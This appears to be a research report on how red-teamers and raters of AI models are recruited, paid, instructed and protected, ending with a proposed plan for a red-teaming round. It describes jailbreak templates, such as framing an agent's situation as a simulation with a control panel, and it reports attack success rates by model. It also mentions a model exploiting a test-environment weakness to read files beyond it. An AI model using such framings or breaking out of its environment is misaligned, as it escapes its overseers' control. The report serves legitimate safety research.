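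In the later competition, people did reuse attacks that worked. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of 63 successful attacks, all from one person and nearly identical. Each presented the situation to the agent as a simulation with a control panel. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other templates also came from one person each. The organisers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but a copy with a few words changed counted as a new entry.

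A template that works almost everywhere is an important discovery for a tester, but training on 63 near-copies of it teaches a model little more than training on one. The organisers limited this repetition in their benchmark by taking at most nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, though one template could still recur across many combinations.

Prizes can also draw people towards the weakest models. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, so if every success earned the same reward, the average attempt on Gemini would have earned 17 times as much. Gray Swan hid the models' names, but competitors could switch freely and would soon have noticed which models were easier to break. They made 19,600 attempts on Gemini and 12,000 on Claude. The attacks that broke Claude were more informative, since they worked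 on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude. Larger prizes for breaking harder models would reward the more useful attacks.

### Salaries, volunteers and early access

Salaried red-teamers, like those paid by the hour, don't lose money when an idea fails. Microsoft's team could therefore connect a language model to speech software and build an entire automated phone scam to see whether it was possible. But employees still have to finish testing before the product ships.

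Volunteers can choose topics that interest them and leave when they get bored or upset, which may make their attacks more varied. The DEF CON attacks covered a wider range of topics than those of STAR's paid red-teamers, although the exercises also differed in other ways. However, organisers can't easily assign volunteers to a tedious or distressing subject, and people with little free time will be missing.

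Points can encourage volunteers to repeat themselves even without money. Participants in the NIST exercise tried to produce as many rule-breaking outputs as possible, and their scores decided who could advance to the final. Kennedy and colleagues report that the finalists had a broad range of backgrounds, but give no figures. An open exercise can attract a wide range of people and then select those who are best at producing many such outputs.

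Early access to a model may be another reward for OpenAI's outside experts. Ahmad and colleagues warn that it can give red-teamers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. The paper treats this as a problem of fairness, but early access could also affect the findings. A researcher who hopes to publish has a reason to look for a surprising failure instead of another example of a known one. A researcher who wants to be invited back might be less willing to report something the company would rather not hear.

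### Judges that competitors learn to satisfy

In the later Gray Swan competition, software checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and an attack had to score above 7 on each. Competitors saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded with 8,648. The success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions, and a developer that published only a percentage could report either figure.

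The software checks are hard to dispute because they test whether the agent made the forbidden payment. The score for concealment is less clear-cut, and people with money at stake will learn what the judge accepts. Competitors in the 2025 competition could appeal unfair rejections to government experts, but nobody appeals when the judge wrongly accepts an attack. The organisers later applied a stricter AI judge before choosing attacks for their benchmark, which would have removed some of those mistakes.

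Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's team uses language models to score simple cases, such as explicit sexual content, but relies on subject experts for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. The team is also writing guidelines with psychologists and other specialists for tests in which a user is in distress. The guidelines will include examples of acceptable and risky responses and rank possible harms by severity. The paper describes the structure of the team's instructions but does not print any attacks.

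### Recent system cards

Developers publish system or model cards with new models, mainly to report how the models behave. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes the company's cards as simple overviews of how a model "was designed and evaluated". That format is not well suited to describing the working conditions of the people who tested the model.

The cards and related reports reveal who some of the testers are. Meta credits its July evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1 to two named teams, including one for red-teaming and alignment (Meta, 2026). For Google's Gemini app, the AI Agent Index quotes the company's statement that "trust and safety teams and external raters conduct red-teaming", and notes that Google doesn't name the outsiders. Anthropic reports an incident, which it rated as low severity, in which an outside partner saw its Mythos 5.1 model exploit a weakness in a test environment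 to read files beyond it.

OpenAI is clearer about what happens to red-teaming results. It describes internal and external red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra, followed by "remediation". In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

"Remediation" could mean training the model on the attacks themselves, writing new training examples on the same theme, or adding a filter that blocks the attacks. Training on the attacks would pass on the red-teamers' habits most directly, while a filter might not change the model at all. For tracing the effect of working conditions, one of the most useful details a developer could add is which method it used.

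### Fifty thousand people and an unpublished standard

The best public figure for the size of a developer's human workforce comes from the disclosure of a security failure. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that filters against biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each, or about 240 a month. It is unknown how many of these exchanges became safety data, and a small group may have done most of the work, as in Anthropic's 2022 programme.

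Anthropic searched the conversations for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of them, and deliberate red-teaming accounted for 378 of the remaining 440. The company could evidently tell which conversations came from red-teaming, so it should be able to count them and the people who wrote them without publishing any of the text.

Anthropic's contracts with vendors set standards for these workers' wellbeing. In a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced on the website ConductAtlas, the company also promises to work only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation". The card does not disclose what the wellbeing standards require. A worker who reads it can't tell whether "fair" means $15 an hour or $50, or whether she may skip a conversation without losing pay, so she can't report a breach.

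### Which secrets protect anyone

Developers give three main reasons for withholding information: misuse, security more broadly, and commercial confidentiality. Ahmad and colleagues point out that publishing a jailbreak before it is widely known could help people who want to use it. When Stanford CRFM asked Google for its largest sources of new human-made data, Google answered that it withholds them "for safety and security reasons" (*Google Transparency Report*). Anthropic cited commercial confidentiality when it declined to describe its data sources.

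Publishing attacks and some instructions carries a risk of misuse, but knowing testers' hourly wages does not help an attacker break a model. The material developers are most willing to publish can be riskier than what they leave out. Ahmad and colleagues' list of what a developer might disclose about red-teaming includes the testers' backgrounds and selected examples of what they found, but not their pay or hours.

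Security is a better argument for keeping some vendors' names private. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a person seeking biological weapons could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person could have used a list of vendors with weak screening to choose where to apply. But vendors advertise for workers, so secrecy can only slow an attacker down, and proper screening would be more effective.

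Commercial confidentiality is the hardest reason for non-disclosure to judge from outside. A rival could learn something about a developer's costs from its pay rates. But thousands of workers already know what they earn, and a developer could publish a range for each kind of work instead of the price in each contract.

Gray Swan has shown that organisers can separate the conditions from the attacks. It published the number of competitors, the prize money and the judging method, but kept most of the successful attacks private. It released 95 that worked on an open model and on none of the closed ones. Each developer in the competition received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, while the British and American government institutes received everything. The same approach would work for most facts about working conditions:

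| Fact | What an attacker could learn | A safer way to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, quotas and time limits | Nothing useful | In full, or as ranges |
| Number of people, and the share of work done by the busiest | Nothing useful | In full |
| Support, rules on opting out, and how often people skip items | Very little | As totals, so that nobody can identify a worker |
| Instructions | Where the limits are, and perhaps a usable attack | Without the examples, but with their number and type |
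| Vendors and their screening | Where to seek a job with access | To an auditor first |
| Topics and languages covered | Which areas nobody has tested | After the developer has tested them |
| Attacks and responses | How to break the model | Only once they no longer work |

Coverage is the hardest item to disclose because it is what outsiders most need to know about a safety dataset, but a list of gaps would also help attackers. If a developer disclosed that nobody had red-teamed its model in Tagalog, some people would soon try attacking it in Tagalog. Delaying publication solves this only if the developer fills the gap in the meantime, and it is under little pressure to do so if nobody else knows about the gap. An outside auditor who sees the list immediately could set a date for publishing it.

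Public bodies are not always more open than companies. Kennedy and colleagues don't name the US government partner behind the CAMLIS exercise, though they argue for public red-teaming partly on the grounds that it serves the public interest. They may have had no choice. But the organisers of the NIST exercise could explain how they awarded the points that decided who reached the final, and say whether anyone was paid, without revealing sensitive information.

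## Practices that the evidence supports

Suppose a developer wants 2,000 new attacks on an English-language chat assistant, labeled for use in training. The developer can plan the round, from recruitment to release, around the findings on instructions, pay, fatigue and raters' backgrounds. Where the evidence gives no number, the plan below uses a cautious guess that a pilot should check.

### Eighty red-teamers

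The best public guide to how long attacks take to write is a small study at the Korean university KAIST, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 20 people who had faced prejudice against graduates of regional universities to get chatbots to repeat it. In 45-minute sessions, they wrote 82 attacks, each person averaging about one every 11 minutes. At that pace, 2,000 attacks would take about 360 hours, or six sessions each for 80 people. Attacks that need specialist knowledge will probably take longer.

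No one may write more than 40 attacks, or 2% of the total. This limit ensures that the effective number of contributors is at least 50. For Anthropic's nearly 39,000 attacks, the effective number was at most 77. The developer recruits through several channels and includes some programmers, because Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote no attacks involving malicious code.

Red-teamers earn an hourly wage, with no quota and no bonus per success. In Mao and colleagues' astronomy experiment, workers paid for their time were the most accurate, though they also had the most idle time. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports interviews with 29 crowdworkers, task designers and platform staff about work with harmful content. One worker earned $12.50 an hour, and several thought $30 to $50 would be fair. This plan therefore pays $30 an hour and counts each 45-minute session as a full hour, so that people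 don't lose money by taking a break.

Before hiring anyone, the developer goes through the 12 questions that Draws and colleagues adapted from a checklist for business decisions. Several lead to simple rules. Workers should know the length of the task before they start, because people who have already invested time may carry on after losing interest. Workers shouldn't see each other's labels. They shouldn't have to worry about having their work rejected, since this fear can drive some people away and leave an unrepresentative group.

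### Four instruction sheets

Software randomly assigns each red-teamer one of four instruction sheets, with 20 people per sheet. Two sheets include example attacks and two don't. In each pair, one sheet defines harm in a sentence and the other lists categories.

The evidence doesn't settle which instruction sheet is best. Examples were associated with higher success rates in simulations by Feffer and colleagues, but with less varied writing in Parmar and colleagues' study of people. Kim and colleagues gave all their participants a card with six optional strategies. In 37 of the 82 attacks, participants used one of these strategies, asking the chatbot to play a prejudiced character. One person used role-play in five of eight attacks and changed the role each time. Since everyone had the card, it is unclear how many would have thought of role-play without it. Participants also said the card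 helped them get started, so removing examples may slow beginners down. As a compromise, this plan gives each person a different set of examples, so that no single pattern reaches everyone.

Red-teamers choose their own topics for the first 1,000 attacks. For the other 1,000, the developer assigns ten topics, with 100 attacks on each. The self-chosen topics come first because an assigned list could influence what people think of. But people will have had more practice by the time they reach the assigned topics, so the developer can't fairly compare success rates between the halves. Assigned topics are necessary because, as Feffer and colleagues point out, an exercise can't rule out harms that its instructions didn't cover.

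Red-teamers also write 500 harmless requests, one for every four attacks, that look like attacks but deserve an answer. The drama teacher's request about a stage prop would be one. *Safety for Whom?* found that adding such requests to the training data greatly reduced over-refusal but also slightly reduced refusals of harmful requests.

### Two labels first, then ten

Red-teamers don't label their own attacks, because raters in Ganguli and colleagues' data agreed more when the attackers' own ratings were left out. Instead, 20 core raters label the attacks using detailed written rules. Such rules greatly increased agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. The raters can also reject both responses to a prompt, which Anthropic's workers couldn't do in 2022.

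The developer pilots the rules on old data. In two pilots by Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across the qualities being labelled. After they rewrote the definitions, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.43, which is still low. They then gave the seven people they hired three 90-minute training sessions, used their questions to improve the definitions, and made no further changes once the real labelling began. The core raters can be trained the same way. If a rule proves wrong halfway through labelling, the developer should give the corrected version a new number and relabel the affected items.

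How many people should label each item depends on what the developer wants to learn. According to *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), one rating on every document ranks systems more reliably than two ratings on half of them. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports that, in three datasets of emotion labels, a second extra label on an item improved prediction only about a third as much as the first. Both results favour labelling more items with fewer labels each. But *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that tests need many more raters per item when they account for each rater's habits. The best number rose from 40 to 100 for the DICES conversations and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset.

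An average over many items needs only a few labels per item, but learning how people differ over a single item takes many more. This plan starts with two labels from core raters for each of the 2,500 attacks and harmless requests. If the core raters disagree on a fifth of them, those 500 items go to a panel of 60 people with varied backgrounds and politics, ten of whom judge each item. The panel also judges 100 randomly chosen items on which the core raters agreed, because two people can miss the same insult. That makes 11,000 labels, compared with 30,000 if every item had 12.

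Panel members give their own views instead of applying the rules, and say separately whether the response would harm them or other people. Nobody has to speak for a whole group. If an item concerns a particular group, several of the ten members should belong to it. Ten answers can reveal a wide split but can't measure it precisely. If five of the ten call a response harmful, the share who would agree in a large population of similar people could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The developer then decides what the rules should say about such cases and records the reason, so that a majority of whoever joined the panel doesn't decide by default.

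### Records of each label

Later users of a dataset can't study fatigue or drift without records of how people worked. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* uses a well-known collection of 24,783 tweets labelled for hate speech. The collection has no record of how accurate any rater was over time, so the researchers had to invent curves for a tiring rater. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping six records:

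| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Instruction version | Patterns copied from one sheet; labels made under an old rule |
| Anonymous worker number | One person's habits; a few people doing most of the work |
| Position in the session, with the date | Tiredness within a session; changes between sessions |
| Time taken | Items that don't fit the schedule |
| Skips and refusals, by topic | Gaps in coverage; missing points of view |
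| Every individual label | Splits that a majority vote would hide |

Core raters see items in random order. As *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* points out, drift in the raters' standard then affects every category of item about equally, so comparisons between categories remain fairly reliable even if the overall rate is wrong. Here, random order keeps that drift from looking like a difference between instruction sheets.

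Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that all raters finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label together online. Setting a window is an easy precaution. Labelling together is riskier because raters may copy each other, which may explain the near-perfect agreement that Abdulmumin and colleagues found. The core raters therefore work separately and discuss difficult items only after submitting their labels.

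Abdulmumin and colleagues also suggest an alert when a rater's average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8. That threshold is too low for harm labels with only two options, because even in random order the average run is at least 2, and it is about 2.4 if 30% of items are harmful. The developer should instead compare each rater's average run with the length expected from that rater's own mix of labels.

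### Two hundred check items

To measure accuracy, the developer mixes in check items whose correct labels specialists have agreed on in advance. Suppose raters start at 90% accuracy and the developer wants to notice a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall (80% power). The number of check items in each period is

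$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{(0.9 - 0.8)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.25}{0.01} = 196$$

or about 200. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much accuracy varies by chance in the two periods. The bottom line is the square of the fall, so smaller changes require far more items. A fall from 90% to 85% would take about 680 per period.

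Over four weeks of labelling, each of the 20 core raters gets ten check items a week, or 200 a week for the group. This adds 800 labels to their 5,000. The formula treats all 200 answers as independent, but one tired rater can fail several checks, so 200 a week is a minimum. Testing every week also makes a false alarm more likely, so the developer should choose one main comparison in advance, such as the first week against the last.

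These checks detect drift in the group, but there are too few to judge one person. A rater with a steady 90% accuracy will get three or more of a week's ten checks wrong about 7% of the time. With 20 raters over four weeks, this would happen about six times even if nobody's accuracy had changed. A manager who dismissed people after one bad week would mostly be dismissing them for bad luck. A better response is to offer a break, go through the mistakes together and look at the next week's checks.

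Check items can't reveal drift on contested cases, because those cases have no agreed answer. In the last week, each core rater therefore relabels ten contested items from the first week, without being told which items are repeats. Suppose 40 of the 200 labels change. If 20 change in each direction, the cause is probably carelessness or uncertainty. If 27 change to "harmful" and 13 to "harmless", the raters have probably become stricter, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, only about 4% of the time.

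Monitoring can make raters' work worse, because people who think that managers are timing them may hurry. Speed also did not predict disagreement in Abdulmumin and colleagues' study. The developer should therefore tell raters what it records and that some items are checks or repeats, and promise not to use their times to set pay or dismiss anyone.

Anthropic's 2022 demographic survey was anonymous, which protected privacy but ruled out comparisons between groups. In this plan, demographic questions are optional, and an outside organisation stores the answers separately from the labels and runs any comparison that needs both. Even without names, a combination of details can identify someone. Four ethnic groups, two genders and three age bands make 24 combinations, so a panel of 60 would average 2.5 people in each. The developer should therefore publish results only for larger groups.

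### Limits on disturbing material

Kim and colleagues took many precautions. They excluded seven of 117 applicants because their questionnaire answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma. They watched participants for distress, offered a breathing exercise after the session and promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. Distress still rose sharply, by an average of slightly more than one standard deviation of the changes. Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heartbeat or shame.

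Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the precautions helped. Attacking a stereotype about oneself may also be harder than most red-teaming. But the study is direct evidence that 45 minutes of red-teaming can upset people even when researchers have screened and supported them. It also shows that a time limit has a drawback, because 14 of the 20 participants wanted more time.

A developer can describe the material in detail and let applicants decide whether to take the work. It should not copy the screening questionnaire, because it would then hold medical information about people it turned down.

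Pendse and colleagues compare mental health support for red-teamers to firefighters' protective gear. In standard occupational safety practice, protective equipment is the last resort, after removing the hazard, replacing it with something safer, adding technical barriers and changing how people work. By the same logic, the developer should first check whether existing data already covers a disturbing topic. In rounds with images or video, the developer can use the tools that Zhang and colleagues list in *AURA*, such as greyscale, blocked faces and muted sound, as long as raters can still see what they need to rate.

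Pendse and colleagues mention a comparison between disturbing material and doses of radiation, but they don't say how many hours of exposure are safe. This plan limits each person to one 45-minute session a day on disturbing topics, followed by 15 paid minutes away from the screen, and to two sessions on any one disturbing topic. Sessions on other topics can last up to 90 minutes. Core raters have the same daily limit, and software spreads the worst items among those who have agreed to see them. Rotation also follows advice for managers of social workers, who can reduce emotional exhaustion by varying the cases they assign.

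Red-teamers use a separate account for attacks, which Pendse and colleagues suggest as a way to leave the attacker's role behind. They can join a weekly discussion with colleagues, or write in a private journal if they would rather not talk. The developer pays for counsellors who are independent of both the developer and the vendor, and who tell workers in writing what stays confidential. Counselling continues for at least a month after the round because distress may appear late.

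### Topics that people decline

Developers should let workers refuse any topic without giving a reason, and change their minds partway through a session. One worker in *Worker Discretion Advised* realised that she could not bear to see people injured only after she had seen a violent fight in a task. Developers should also name specific topics instead of asking about "sensitive content", because some of the people interviewed took that phrase to mean private information about workers.

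Workers who refuse a harmful task should not lose pay or have to do extra work to earn it. A platform representative in the same study proposed letting workers swap one harmful item for five harmless ones at the same pay, but people who refused would then do more work for the same money. A developer that pays by the hour can instead give them other work for the same length of time. Some task designers were also uneasy about paying more for disturbing tasks, because the money might tempt people to ignore their limits, so under this plan the rate is the same for every topic.

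These choices protect workers but can leave gaps in the data. A topic that needs 100 attacks would take about 25 sessions, which requires 13 willing people if each is limited to two sessions. If only eight of the 80 red-teamers accept, they will write about 66 attacks, 34 fewer than the topic needs.

The developer should expect this and reserve part of its budget. It shouldn't ask the same eight people to exceed their limit, because they would become the most exposed workers and the only source of ideas. It can recruit people who already know the subject, such as former content moderators, and give them the same limits and support. If too few accept, it can look for older attacks or ask a model to write variations on the existing 66. It should mark the variations in its records, because they add few new ideas. It should report any remaining gap as untested rather than as a low rate of harm.

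Refusals can distort labels too. In the earlier example, the overall preference shifted towards a response containing an insult when the raters who recognised the insult halved their hours. The developer can restore the balance by recruiting more people with similar backgrounds. It could also count each remaining judgement from that group twice, but this works only if the raters who kept working think like those who stopped. The developer needs the skip records to know that anyone stopped.

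### Work that models can take over

A model can try thousands of small changes to an attack without getting tired or upset. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports higher success rates for automated attacks on most of the challenges it compares, especially those that reward systematic searching. People sometimes did better on challenges that called for creative reasoning. This supports having people look for new approaches and using models to test how widely each one works.

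In this plan, models rerun old attacks and write variations after people have finished, because people who saw the models' attacks first might copy them. The models' attacks are recorded separately from the 2,000.

One red-teamer interviewed by Ren and colleagues argued that specialists in each field should write the first attacks and principles for automated tools, because a tool has nothing to work from in a new area. The instructions to the attacking model influence everything it writes, so the developer should test several versions and record them, as it does with instructions for human red-teamers.

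Automation also shifts people's exposure to harmful content from writing it to reading it. Feffer and colleagues had no human red-teamers, but they read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed their models' output. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, cite content moderation as a warning, because automation there brought pressure to work faster without more support. They suggest using automation to build people's skills instead, for example with training material that gradually becomes more severe. The core raters' training can start with mild cases for the same reason.

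Model raters can handle the obvious cases, but people still need to check the responses the model rates harmless. If a model rates 1,000 responses harmless and people find no mistakes in a random sample of 100, the true error rate could still be about 3%, which would mean around 30 harmful responses among the 1,000. Finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 would lower that limit to about 1%. The checkers should not see the model's ratings, because they may simply agree with them.

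### What to release

If a label takes three minutes, all the paid work comes to roughly 1,250 hours, or about $37,500 at $30 an hour, before management and counselling. To make the results useful beyond this round, the developer should follow Geva and colleagues' advice to use different writers for training and testing. It can hold back all the attacks by 16 of the 80 red-teamers, four who used each instruction sheet, as a test set. It can also train on attacks from three of the sheets and test on attacks from the fourth, to see whether the model has learned to handle only the patterns that particular instructions encourage.

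Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without the instructions given to the red-teamers. If the full text is too risky to publish, they recommend describing it along the thirteen dimensions they found in earlier exercises, such as length, examples and definition of harm. The developer should publish this description with the pay, the time limits, the share of work done by the busiest workers and the number of refusals, but not the working attacks. The developer can share individual labels with outside researchers who agree not to identify workers.

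### How strong the evidence is

The table grades each practice by the work closest to red-teaming in which researchers have tested it. The "Red-teaming" grade includes comparisons that did not assign people at random.

| Practice | Grade | Main evidence and its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Try several instruction sheets | Tested in red-teaming | Success varied with the sheet (Feffer and colleagues), but models wrote the attacks |
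| Mix open and assigned topics | Tested in red-teaming | Assignments spread attacks evenly across groups (Weidinger and colleagues), but people and models also differed between exercises |
| Separate writing from labelling | Tested in red-teaming | Agreement rose without attackers' own ratings (Ganguli and colleagues); one dataset |
| Use varied raters on contested items | Tested in red-teaming | Members of targeted groups found more violations (Weidinger and colleagues), but had different instructions |
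| Limit or vary examples | Tested in similar work | People copied patterns from examples (Parmar and colleagues) |
| Give raters detailed rules | Tested in similar work | Agreement rose sharply in a randomised experiment (Röttger and colleagues) |
| Pay for time | Tested in similar work | Time-paid workers were most accurate (Mao and colleagues), in an astronomy task |
| Repeat hidden items | Tested in similar work | Raters often changed their answers (Abercrombie and colleagues) |
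| Label each batch within 48 hours | Reasoning and testimony | Agreement was higher for labels made close together (Abdulmumin and colleagues), but nobody has tested the deadline |
| Cap each person's share | Reasoning and testimony | Models learned writers' habits (Geva and colleagues), but nobody has tested a cap |
| Let people refuse or skip without losing pay | Reasoning and testimony | Workers asked for it (*Worker Discretion Advised*); effect on data unknown |
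| Limit sessions and provide breaks | Reasoning and testimony | Distress rose despite precautions (Kim and colleagues); no comparison group |
| Rotate topics and offer peer support and counselling | Reasoning and testimony | Advice from other professions (Pendse and colleagues) |

None of the evidence in the table comes from an experiment that randomly assigned human red-teamers to different conditions. The plan would randomly assign 40 people to write attacks with examples and 40 to write them without. The developer could then calculate the effective number of tactics for each person and compare the two groups. The comparison has to count each person as one data point, so 2,000 attacks would provide only 80. It would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large. To detect smaller effects reliably, several developers would have to run the same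 comparison and combine their results.
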